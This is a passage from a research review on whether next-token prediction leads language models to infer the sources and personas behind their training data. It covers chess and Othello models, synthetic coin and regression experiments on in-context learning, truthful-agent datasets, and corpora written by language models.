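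Random games therefore have a single source, so a model gains nothing by inferring which source produced a game. In the two-by-two comparison of objectives and data, the synthetic Othello-GPT is a case of next-token prediction on data that no agents produced. Its success is good evidence that prediction can produce a model of a hidden world even when no humans wrote the data. It doesn't show whether prediction also produces personas, because even an ideal predictor of these games would not represent any.

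The copy trained on championship games shows the influence of its human players. Li and colleagues measured how much editing each square changed the probability of the model's chosen move. In the synthetic copy, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In the championship copy, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if experts choose moves by looking at the whole board. Both copies had the same objective, so the difference must come from the games. This result concerns expert play in general, and the researchers did not test whether the championship copy could tell one expert from another.

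The championship copy's higher error rate may be due more to its much smaller training set than to strategic play making the rules harder to learn. Yuan and Søgaard found that GPT-2 without earlier pretraining had an error rate of 5.6% after training on the full championship set and 13.6% after training on 200,000 synthetic games, even though the championship set is smaller. This comparison is rough because each version was tested on the kind of games it was trained on, and human games probably repeat familiar positions more often.

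### A chess model that estimates skill

Testing whether prediction leads a model to represent players requires games by players who differ. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict games one character at a time, using 16 million games between people on the chess site Lichess. The training data included the moves but not the players' Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players.

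The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% when applied to a network with random weights. Karvonen then edited the model's internal representation of the board to remove a piece the model was about to move. After this edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5% without the edit.

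Karvonen next tested whether the model represents the players' skill. He first trained a probe to estimate White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. The gap was small partly because most ratings in the data fell between 1550 and 1900. He then tried the easier task of separating players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. Accuracy was 90.5% on the trained 16-layer model and 69.3% on a network of the same size with random weights.

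The random-weights baseline matters because even an untrained network passes on some information about the moves, and a probe can learn to use it. Training therefore accounts for only about 21 percentage points of the 90.5%. The probe might also be detecting the overall level of play rather than White's skill, since chess sites usually pair players of similar strength.

To see whether the model uses its estimate of skill, Karvonen averaged its activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave him a skill direction that he could add to or subtract from the model's activations. The models then played the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, roughly 1300 Elo. Some games began from the normal starting position and others from a position reached by 20 random moves.

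| Model and starting position | Win rate without steering | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drop from subtracting the direction is weak evidence by itself, because almost any damage to a chess model would make it lose more games. Karvonen found that the steered models still made legal moves more than 98% of the time, so any damage would have to be limited. The gains from a normal start are small, and he reports the best of several steering settings, which would tend to exaggerate them. The gain after random moves is much harder to explain away, because random damage would not raise the larger model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

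Karvonen argues that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the model predicts weak moves. His skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. We would expect this from Bayes' rule. If weak players blunder on 10% of their moves and strong players on 2%, and both kinds are equally common, then a player who blunders on five of the first ten moves is about 2,000 times more likely to be weak than strong. Neither kind of player made the random moves, but an ideal predictor limited to these two possibilities has to choose between them.

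The chess model could play better than it did, but it played badly because the context pointed to a weak player. A language model shows the same effect when it gives worse answers after a page of conspiracy theories. The chess model had never trained on prose, so persona-like behavior does not require text in which people express beliefs.

A model seems to learn to estimate skill only if the players in its training data differ in skill. In the games Karvonen used, skill varied widely between players and stayed fairly steady within a game, so early moves helped to predict later ones. Karvonen did not train a matching model on players of equal strength, which would have tested this directly, or test whether the model could recognize individuals. Thousands of players share the same skill level, so a model could estimate a player's skill without representing the person in more detail.

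### Models that receive the rating as input

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess model that gets both players' ratings at the start of every game. Each rating is a blend of two learned tokens, one for a weak player rated 500 and one for a strong player rated 3000, so a rating of 1500 is 60% weak token and 40% strong token. Allie trained on 91 million Lichess games. Its most probable move matched the human's 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for Maia, an earlier set of nine networks that each learned from players in a different rating range.

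Allie is given the rating, like the byline in the "colour" example, so it gains nothing by inferring the rating, although inferring a player's style could still help. Allie is therefore weaker evidence than Karvonen's model that prediction leads to inferences about players. It is better evidence about whether a predictor can act as a given kind of player, because people played against it on Lichess. Allie and Maia together played 7,483 games against 2,412 people.

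When Allie set its rating to match the opponent's and sampled moves from its predictions, it performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. The label specified the higher rating, but the model's predictions did not contain play of that strength. Zhang and colleagues closed the gap with search, in which the program plays out possible continuations before it moves. The program searched more in positions where the model predicted that a person would think for longer. With this addition, it performed at 2528 against the strongest group.

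A model can represent that a player is strong and still be unable to play as well, because a strong human may spend a minute calculating a move that the network has to predict in one pass. Average accuracy hardly reflects this limitation. Adding search raised performance against the strongest players by almost 400 points, but the share of human moves matched over the whole test set rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

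Allie is also a less pure case of next-token prediction on games. It learned to predict thinking time and the winner as well as moves. Its training started from the weights of GPT-2, which was trained on web text, while Karvonen's models started from random weights.

### Training to win

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning. Given the first fifteen moves of a cautious club player who avoids exchanging pieces, a next-token model trained on human games can predict more caution and the mistakes typical of that level. AlphaZero would look for the move most likely to win. If the club player's next move was a blunder, predicting it would reduce the next-token model's training loss, but playing it would make AlphaZero less likely to win.

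This kind of training does produce detailed representations, but of different things. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, and found information in its activations about moves up to seven ahead, though the signal for the seventh was faint. It also found evidence that the network considers alternative lines of play. These representations help the network choose a strong move, regardless of who is playing.

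The contrast does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the systems also differ in their inputs and training data. The network that Cruz examined takes only the current board as input, so it could not use a player's earlier moves under any objective. Maia also takes only the board, yet it imitates people because it learned to predict their moves. AlphaZero trained only on games it played against itself, so neither its data nor its objective involved human players. Both accounts therefore predict that a system like AlphaZero will not simulate personas.

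The models in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) could be used for a better comparison. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models on six sets of games with four training targets. One target was ordinary next-token prediction. Another gave equal probability to every legal option at each step, whatever the player did. When a model is trained on human games with this target, information about the players' strength cannot reduce its loss, because the right answer depends only on the position.

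Balogh and Jelasity trained models with both targets on the same 16 million Lichess games. If a skill probe worked well on the next-token model but no better than the random-weights baseline on the other, the difference would come from the objective, because both models were trained on the same variety of players. Their experiments test whether moves are legal, so they do not settle this. They also trained next-token models on eight million games in which Stockfish always played White. This comes close to the case janus left open, a predictor trained only on one optimizing agent, but an answer would require testing whether the model plays to win in unfamiliar positions.

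### Whether the represented boards are coherent

A model can score high on legal moves without representing the board well. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that always gives every column the same probability does not track the board at all. But every column still has room in more than 99% of the possible positions, so any move the model outputs there is legal.

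Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests that use longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is legal from only one of them, the model should allow it only after the sequence that leads to that state.

They applied these tests to transformers trained to predict turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Nevertheless, a model trained on shortest routes found only 20% of the continuations that distinguish one state from another. A model trained on random walks found essentially all of them, but often failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. The map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained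 streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

These faults affected what the models could do. When the researchers replaced 10% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. Under the same disruption, almost all of the random-walk model's routes remained valid.

On Othello, the model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and the one trained on championship games did badly. Vafa and colleagues conclude that models recover more structure from random or synthetic data than from real-world data. But the Othello training sets also differed greatly in size, and the results for chess are mixed. Balogh and Jelasity had their chess models play Black against an opponent who made random legal moves, and counted the games in which the model made an illegal move. With 500,000 training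 games of each kind, this happened in 95% of games for the next-token model trained on random play and 82% for the one trained on high-quality games. When White instead played the moves to which the model gave the highest probability, the model trained on random play did better, making illegal moves in 42% of games compared with 51% for the other.

Balogh and Jelasity also built an opponent that chooses the legal moves most likely to lead to an illegal reply. It caused an illegal move in at least 97% of games against every model trained on random play, and all 24 models made errors. The test is demanding because one illegal move anywhere in a game counts as a failure. Even without such an opponent, a model with a 99.8% legal move rate would make an illegal move in about 10% of games in which it moves 50 times, if its errors were independent.

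Another of their findings seems to conflict with Karvonen's. In most of their models, the board that a probe could read had no causal role in the next prediction. The difference may be partly because their probes read the last layer. When Karvonen edited single layers of his 8-layer model, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board after his best middle-layer edit, compared with 42.5% after a last-layer edit and 41% with no edit. The model may have already computed its move by the last layer and no longer use the board.

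Othello-GPT may not rely on one complete board either. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game it often identifies the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes correct. They suggest that it also uses simpler rules, perhaps about whether an empty square is surrounded by discs of one color. Edits to the represented board still worked in these endgames, with 0.112 errors per position, so the model seems to use both the board and simpler rules. Balogh and Jelasity cite later work in which jylin04 and colleagues (2024) call the model's world representation fragmented.

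### What this means for evidence about players

These criticisms count against the strongest version of the objective-based account, in which training on prediction recovers the exact rule behind the data. The Manhattan models predicted the next turn almost perfectly but still learned an incorrect map. As in Greenblatt's examples, low loss on ordinary sequences did little to determine how the models would behave in unusual situations.

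Evidence that a chess model's representation of the board is fragmented casts less doubt on whether the model estimates player skill. A rough estimate of a player's strength can improve predictions even if the model sometimes gets a bishop's position wrong. Karvonen's evidence for the skill estimate also comes from a separate probe and separate steering tests. The skill estimate could still be as fragmented as the board representation. It might combine a count of blunders with a list of openings that strong players like, and these cues could conflict in an unusual game.

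One of the tests by Vafa and colleagues can also mislead when the games come from people. They count a continuation as allowed only if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, 1% in their main experiments. In human games, a legal but terrible move may fall below that threshold after an opening that suggests a master and above it after one that suggests a beginner, even if both openings lead to the same board. The test would then show the model failing to recognize that the states are the same, although it would be right to treat the two games differently. If a model infers what kind of players produced a game, the relevant state includes the players as well as the board, so a fair test would compare games that match in both.

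## Experiments that vary the number and structure of sources in synthetic data

In a synthetic dataset, researchers can choose how many sources there are, how much the sources differ and how long each one lasts, which they can't do with web text or human games. By training every model on prediction and changing only the sources, they can test whether simulator-like behavior requires a variety of sources.

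Most of these experiments measure in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a sequence, even though its parameters stay the same. A model can do this by inferring a source from the context, but there are other ways.

### One coin and many coins

A single coin flipped forever is an ergodic process, which means that any one long record of the flips has the same statistics as all possible records together. If each record instead comes from one coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases, the process is non-ergodic. A record from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time never comes to resemble the average over the bag, however long it runs. Web text is similar, since a cookery blog doesn't become more like the average of the internet as it goes on.

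Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues trained five-layer transformers on such a bag of coins in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. They spaced the biases of N coins evenly, so that coin n lands heads with probability n/(N + 1). With three coins, the probabilities are 25%, 50% and 75%. Each training sequence consisted of about 100 flips of one coin picked at random, with no label identifying the coin. They then measured the average loss at each position in the sequence.

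For comparison, one can calculate the loss of an ideal predictor that is given the set of coins in the bag but not which coin produced the sequence.

| Coins in the bag | Before any flips (bits) | After 1 flip | After 10 flips | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (fair) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The loss of the trained transformers converged to the ideal curves. The excess over the eventual loss shrinks exponentially with sequence length when there are few coins, but much more slowly when there are very many. In the second case, once the sequence is long, the number of flips must double to halve the excess.

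A single biased coin gives a flat curve too. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the loss is 0.72 bits at every position. A network trained on this coin can store the 80% in its parameters and ignore the context. After twenty tails in a row, its best prediction would still be 80% heads, because it was trained on no other coin.

How well a model predicts one source also depends on which other sources were in its training data, and more variety can make its predictions worse. Riechers and colleagues gave sequences from a fair coin to networks that had been trained on several coins, and the loss rose at first. After one head, a network trained on very many coins should predict another head with a probability of two thirds, which on a fair coin gives an average loss of 1.08 bits instead of 1. The loss falls again only after enough flips to show that the coin is roughly fair.

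Riechers and colleagues call in-context learning a mathematically inevitable consequence of minimizing next-token loss. The one-coin case shows that this holds only if earlier tokens carry information about later ones. Many single sources meet that condition, including one of the paper's examples, a process in which 1s always come in runs of even length. A reader who starts in the middle of a run doesn't know whether another 1 must follow, and the loss falls as the context makes this clear. Because the loss can fall this way with only one source, a falling loss curve is not in itself evidence that a model is telling sources apart.

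Another of their datasets does require the model to tell sources apart. Half the sequences come from a toy version of a book about Mr. Wonka and half from one about Mr. Dursley, with filler words in between. The first time "Mr." appears, the model cannot predict which name follows. After that, it can predict the name with near certainty. Transformers can solve this with an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, cannot implement an induction head, but it reached almost the same loss as the transformer at every position.

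### Sources that last for a whole document

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset with richer sources than a coin, which has only one property to infer. The dataset has 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Each document came from one of five hidden Markov models, which the researchers call concepts. The concepts differ in how they move between hidden states.

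Xie and colleagues trained models on these documents and then prompted them with up to 64 short examples, all from the same concept, with a separator between them. The model had to supply the last token of one more example. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

They then changed the training data. When every document came from the same concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer helped. In-context learning also failed when the data contained every possible transition between tokens, but at random. These random data are about as varied as data can be, but they lack the consistency within a document that Andreas's encyclopedia articles had.

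A prompt made of examples is an unnatural document, and Xie and colleagues worked out when a predictor can see past this. In a short biography, a nationality usually leads on to an occupation. In a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", each nationality leads on to another name. These joins are misleading evidence about the kind of document. An ideal predictor still settles on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided that for every rival concept

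sum of the divergences at each token of an example > error from starting and joining examples

Here the divergence is the average evidence that a token gives for the right concept over the rival. Suppose that each token provides 0.3 bits of evidence, and that the start of an example and the join between examples can together add up to 2 bits of misleading evidence. Seven-token examples would then succeed, but six-token examples might fail because they provide only 1.8 bits. If two concepts are too similar to meet the condition, they also make similar predictions, so confusing them affects the predictions less.

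This condition applies to authors too. Two columnists who differ on only one subject are distinct sources, but a model can't infer which of them wrote a page about another subject, and it doesn't need to in order to predict that page.

The same experiments show again that loss does not determine how a model behaves. On one version of the dataset, transformers with 12 and 16 layers both had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents, but their accuracies on the prompts were 81% and 85%. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had a slightly higher loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%. The researchers suggest that LSTMs did well because they resemble hidden Markov models.

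In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were not in the training data. The models had learned to recognize the five concepts they were trained on but could not adapt to new ones.

### From a list of sources to a general method

A model that simulates people has to continue text by writers it has never encountered. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many sources a model must train on before it can handle new ones.

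Each source in their experiment is a list of eight numbers, called weights. An example consists of eight random inputs and an output, which is calculated by multiplying each input by its weight, summing the results and adding noise. A sequence contains up to 16 examples from one source, and the model has to predict each output. The model is still trained to predict what comes next, but the loss is the squared error because the outputs are continuous. The researchers drew a fixed set of M sources at random and trained transformers only on sequences from that set.

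Two ideal predictors serve as benchmarks. The first assumes that the source is one of the M in the training set and averages their predictions, counting more heavily those that have fitted the examples better so far. No predictor can have a lower training loss. The second, ridge regression, assumes that the source's weights could be any numbers drawn from a bell curve, and it is the best predictor for new sources. Suppose that each source has only one weight, and that the sources in the training set have weights of 1 and 3. After many examples from a new source with a weight of 2.4, the first predictor's estimate of the weight approaches 3, while ridge regression's approaches 2.4.

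With up to about 64 training sources, the transformers behaved like the fixed-list predictor, doing very well on sources from training and badly on new ones. As the number of sources grew, they behaved more like ridge regression and did much better on new sources than the fixed-list predictor could. Training on more sequences from each source made the model more like the fixed-list predictor below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 sources, and more like ridge regression above it.

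The training objective alone does not easily explain this result. The training loss is lowest for the predictor that stores the list, even when the list has 30,000 entries. The transformers that could handle new sources had a slightly higher training loss than that predictor, so their ability came partly from not fully minimizing the objective. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, lowered the threshold. Using more layers or wider layers raised it, presumably because a larger model can store a longer list.

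*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) disputes the claim that, as training continues, a model above the threshold only gets closer to the general solution. In its experiments, these models moved closer to both the general and the memorized solutions, and in some settings they approached the memorized one faster. If that trend continued for long enough, they might end up relying on the memorized solution. The threshold would then depend on the length of training as well as the number of sources.

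*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes the same kind of temporary generalization, in which a model first finds the general solution and later memorizes its training tasks. But it also proposes that above some critical level of task diversity, a model never memorizes them, and two ways of estimating that level gave consistent results. The dispute therefore remains open. A mathematical model in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the basic difference between training on few tasks and training on many. With few tasks, the loss on new tests rises during training even as the training loss falls, while with many tasks both fall.

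The number of sources is also an incomplete measure of diversity, because thousands of sources might all resemble each other. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each task as a direction in space and trains models only on tasks within a certain angle of one central direction, where an angle of 180 degrees includes every direction. Models trained on a narrow range failed on tasks outside it, while models trained on a range of about 120 degrees or more did well in every direction. This threshold hardly changed with the number of dimensions. By analogy, training on a million similar authors could teach a model to adapt to another author of that kind but not to a very different one. The experiments used only linear tasks, so it is unknown whether such a threshold exists for writers.

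### Rare items that come in clusters

A model can sometimes predict equally well from memory or from the context, and the training data then affect which it learns to use. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight labeled characters and then a ninth, whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the label. In some sequences, which the researchers call bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy the label from there.

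To find out which method a model had learned, the researchers tested it on characters it had never seen. They labeled one new character 0 and another 1, reassigned the labels for each sequence, and showed four examples of each character. The model could not have memorized these labels, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the context.

Transformers used the context more when a larger share of the training sequences were bursty, and as the number of different characters increased from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. They also used it more when each character had several possible labels, with one label used consistently within a sequence, and when each character came in 20 versions by 20 different people instead of always being the same image. All these changes make memorizing harder or less useful.

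Most of these models learned either to memorize or to use the context, and some that began by using the context lost the ability later in training. A model kept both abilities when a few characters were common and most were rare, with each character's frequency proportional to one divided by its rank. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly this pattern. If text is distributed across authors in a similar way, a model might memorize how a few famous writers write and still learn to infer a stranger's style from the page. Chan and colleagues did not study authors, so this is only an analogy. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarizes later work that also found that, without these properties of the data, in-context learning appears much later in training or not at all.

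Chan and colleagues computed the loss only on the final label, so they did not train their models to predict every next token. They list next-token and masked-token prediction among the things still to test. Their results show how the data can favor using the context under one predictive objective, but may not carry over exactly to language models.

### Where architecture made a difference

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, neither simple recurrent networks nor LSTMs did better than chance on new characters, even with the same data, depth and number of parameters as the transformers and a wide search over training settings. This seems to contradict the work on hidden Markov models, where LSTMs did better than transformers, and the Wonka and Dursley experiment, where the two did equally well.

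However, the two experiments where recurrent networks succeeded required them to recognize a source that had appeared in training, whereas Chan and colleagues tested networks on unfamiliar characters with new labels. Riechers and colleagues limit their claim to contexts like those in the training data and leave open how different architectures behave in other contexts. Plausibly, any network good enough at prediction learns to recognize familiar sources, while the ability to adapt to unfamiliar ones depends more on how the network works. No single experiment has tested this across all these tasks.

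A model's failure to simulate a new source may therefore be due to its architecture, and not to the objective or the data.

### Agents that tell the truth together

Joshi and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which each source, like a person and unlike a coin or a linear function, is right about some things and wrong about others. They used it to test their idea that a model learns a truthful persona only if truthful agents have something in common.

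The data consist of equations such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5", where A is the agent and "op" is an invented operator. Every operator has two readings, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. If the true reading is addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful agent usually writes 5 and an untruthful one usually writes 1. An agent that is truthful about an operator uses the true reading between 80% and 100% of the time, and an untruthful one between 0% and 20%. The model, a four-layer transformer, learned to predict these equations token by token.

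The first experiment had four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. In one condition, agents A and B were truthful about every operator and C and D about none, so the truthful agents formed a cluster. In the other, each agent was truthful about a separate, non-overlapping set of operators. Only the pattern of agreement among the agents differed between the conditions.

The researchers then trained a probe on the model's activations at the equals sign to predict whether the answer would be truthful. They trained it on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. The probe scored higher in the clustered condition at every number of operators, and its scores varied more when there was no cluster.

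This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a probe in the clustered condition could succeed just by detecting whether the agent was A or B, which settles whether the answer is likely to be truthful for every operator. Each equation begins with the agent's name, so the model does not need to represent truthfulness. In the other condition, the agent's name does not help with operators the probe has not seen. The two conditions also differ in how common true answers are. If each operator has exactly one truthful agent in the other condition, about 30% of its equations are true, compared with about half in the clustered condition.

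The second experiment is more informative because it tests the model's own predictions. It used seven agents and four operators that combined digits in arbitrary ways. For example, given the inputs 37 and 25, the true reading of the first operator gives 9 and the false one gives 37. Agents A, B and C used all four operators in training. Agents D, E, F and G used only the first three, so the experiment could test what the model predicted each of them would do with the fourth. D was untruthful about all three operators it used, G was truthful about all three, and E and F were in between.

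In the clustered condition, A and B were truthful about all four operators, and C was untruthful about all of them. The model then predicted truthful answers from G about the fourth operator and untruthful ones from D. The results for these two agents varied little across ten repetitions with different operator definitions. In the other condition, A, B and C were each truthful about two of the four operators, with little overlap. The model's predictions showed no clear pattern across agents, and it predicted that G, the most truthful of the new agents, would give the false answer. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the known agent most similar to G, which was untruthful about the fourth operator.

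Their explanation for G suggests that the model expects a new agent to behave like the most similar agent it already knows, a simple rule that fits both conditions. If the model follows this rule, it drew inferences about the source even when the truthful agents had nothing in common, but it did not form a general idea of a truthful agent. A cluster changes the result because the agents most similar to G then agree with G about everything. Truth in this dataset is whatever one group of agents agrees on. The model could not have learned it from the arithmetic, because either reading of an operator could equally have been labeled true.

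The researchers also tested whether the model computes an answer only after selecting a persona. For equations with the fourth operator, they trained one probe to read the truthful answer from the last layer and another to read the untruthful answer. Across the four new agents, the probes recovered the truthful answer 92% to 100% of the time and the untruthful one 79% to 96% of the time. Control probes, trained to read the answer to an unrelated operation, were correct at most 48% of the time. The model therefore seems to compute both answers for every agent and select one. If real language models do the same, a model that repeats a myth for one character may also have computed the correct answer.

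### Recognizing an agent without a label

Each equation in Joshi and colleagues' data starts with the agent's name, so they tested how a model generalizes about a known agent rather than how it identifies one. They acknowledge this gap. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) closed part of it with a one-layer transformer. In its data, true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so whether an early statement is true helps to predict how a later one will end.

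The network memorized individual facts within a few steps. It learned to separate true statements from false ones only after much longer training, and learning this lowered its loss further. This order makes sense, because a reader who does not know the facts cannot notice when a writer gets them wrong. Recognizing a source may require knowledge that the model must first learn from other text.

Groups of similar sources also affect how a model uses a short context. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, analyze an ideal predictor trained on linear tasks that fall into groups. As examples arrive, the predictor updates both the probability of each group and its estimate of the task within each group. The choice of group dominates when there are few examples, so the predictor relies on what it learned in training, but with many examples it learns the particular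 task.

This means the error can rise before it falls if the first few examples happen to point to the wrong group. The analysis also implies that examples with random labels should help at first, because they still reveal the kind of task, and hurt later, when the predictor starts to fit the labels. Lin and Lee found this pattern in several large language models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. Similarly, a model given text by an unfamiliar writer might first base its predictions on a general type, such as a doctor or a conspiracy theorist, and adjust to the individual only over a longer passage.

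### The truthful persona in a real model

Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of the same structure in Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model. They fine-tuned it on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When they fine-tuned it on untruthful answers instead, the share fell to 10%. The test questions were about different facts, so the model could not have learned the answers from fine-tuning. A quarter of the fine-tuning data also worked as well as all of it. A truthful persona that already existed in the model would explain both the improvement on new questions and how little data it required.

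Practice at answering questions does not explain the gain, because fine-tuning on the same amount of data from two ordinary question-answering datasets left the share at 24% and 38%. A probe on the original model could also predict to some extent, before the model began its answer, whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, peaked at about 65%.

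The main alternative explanation, which the researchers name, is that fine-tuning may have taught the model to reject the premise of a question, which the ordinary datasets would not teach. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the correct answer. The probe may likewise have detected the style of a question or a false assumption in it. Scores also depended on who judged the answers. The figures of 39% and 74% came from an automatic judge, while the researchers' own ratings rose from 32% to 58%.

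A second test set consisted of common misconceptions from another benchmark. Truthful fine-tuning raised the score on this set only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error of about 10 points. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%, a clear effect. The tendency to give false answers thus carried over to the new questions better than the tendency to give true ones.

Even without these problems, the Alpaca results could not show where the persona came from, because the researchers did not change the model's pretraining data. Instruction tuning could itself have strengthened a helpful, truthful character. The arithmetic experiments provide the evidence that structure in the training data matters.

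### How much variety is enough

Training data from two coins or two books is enough to make a model infer which source a sequence came from. Source diversity is a precondition in the minimal sense that the data must have more than one source. One person can supply several sources. A novelist who writes in the voices of twenty characters supplies twenty, and someone who writes differently to a bank and to a friend supplies two.

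Whether data is formally ergodic also matters less than how long a difference between sources lasts within the context. For example, a machine could flip one coin 10,000 times, switch to another at random, and repeat this forever. The process is ergodic, since any sufficiently long record includes all the coins in their usual proportions. But a model that reads 100 flips at a time will almost always see only one coin, so it gains nearly as much from inferring which coin it is as it would with the bag. The gain would vanish if the machine switched coins after every flip, as it did when a coin flip chose the author of each word.

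Training on more varied sources gives a network abilities that training on a few does not. A network trained on data from five hidden Markov models learned to recognize those five, while one trained on tens of thousands of regression tasks learned to handle tasks it had never seen, at least for as long as the training lasted. Even then, the tasks had to cover enough of the possible range. To learn a general persona such as "a truthful writer", a model needs sources that have something in common as well as differences. If a thousand people are each right about a different subject and write in unrelated styles, a model can learn each individual but has little reason to group them as truthful.

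Having many sources is therefore not enough, and the data-based account is strongest when it refers to the structure of a corpus as well as its size or variety. Like Andreas's experiment, these experiments all used a predictive loss, so they cannot show what effect the structure would have without one. Their sources were also far simpler than a person, and most contexts were short. A web page can reveal an author's profession, age, mood and opinions at once, and these clues may point to different groups.

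## Language models trained on narrow, synthetic or edited text

Researchers have less control over the sources of natural language than over those of synthetic sequences, but they can still restrict a corpus to one kind of text, have a language model write the corpus, or add and remove particular documents.

### Corpora written by language models

TinyStories, which Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li released in 2023, is a corpus of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. Each prompt listed a few random words to include, and some also asked for dialogue or an unhappy ending. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained only on these stories, could write fluent stories of the same kind. GPT-4 graded the models' stories for grammar, creativity and consistency, but these grades don't show whether a model can change its voice.

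Even if the stories share one voice, they can have different hidden causes. A request for an unhappy ending affects the whole story, but the model is trained on the story without the request. It can lower its loss by inferring the request from the opening, much as a model trained on web text can by inferring the author. The objective-based account predicts that a TinyStories model will make this inference, but the grades don't measure whether it does.

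Microsoft's phi series began the same year with phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for writing code. Its training set combined about 6 billion tokens of filtered code from the web with about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Microsoft mainly reported phi-1's scores on programming problems and, for later phi models, scores on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. These scores don't show whether a model would continue an angry letter in the same tone or switch to that of a textbook.

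Newer synthetic corpora are much larger. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on how documents in a pretraining set relate to each other, then used it to write a large new corpus for training alongside the original. They trained models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. The method achieved up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times more unique data would have brought. They found that a synthetic document typically presents the core concept of an existing document in a new narration. *BeyondWeb* examines which web documents to rephrase, and how, for training at a similar scale.

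These results also measure performance. They don't show whether a rewritten document keeps the original author's voice or takes on the voice of the model that rewrote it, so they can't show whether models trained on synthetic text can write as different authors.

### Human diversity at second hand

Even a direct test would be hard to interpret, because the models that write synthetic text learned from human text. If a model learned perfectly from the two authors in the "colour" example, nearly every document it wrote would look like the work of one or the other. Inferring the author would help a new model trained only on these documents predict text as much as it helps a model trained on the originals, even though no human wrote the new model's training data.

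A generator can also lose some of the diversity. Suppose that author A wrote 90% of the documents and author B wrote 10%. At the word's first occurrence, "colour" then has a probability of 82% and "color" 18%. Developers often sample in a way that makes likely tokens even more likely. If they square the two probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1, "color" falls to less than 5%, and most of B's documents disappear from the new corpus. Kang and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models suggests that post-training can narrow the range further.

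If a model trained on synthetic text can write as many different people, it may have learned this from human diversity that the model that generated the text reproduced. If it writes in only one voice, the generating model may have reproduced too little of that diversity, so the result wouldn't show that next-token prediction fails to produce personas.

Researchers can reduce the problem by generating two corpora with the same model and changing only what they ask it to write. Both corpora then derive indirectly from the same human text, so that text can't by itself explain a difference between the models trained on them.

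### Text from a single period

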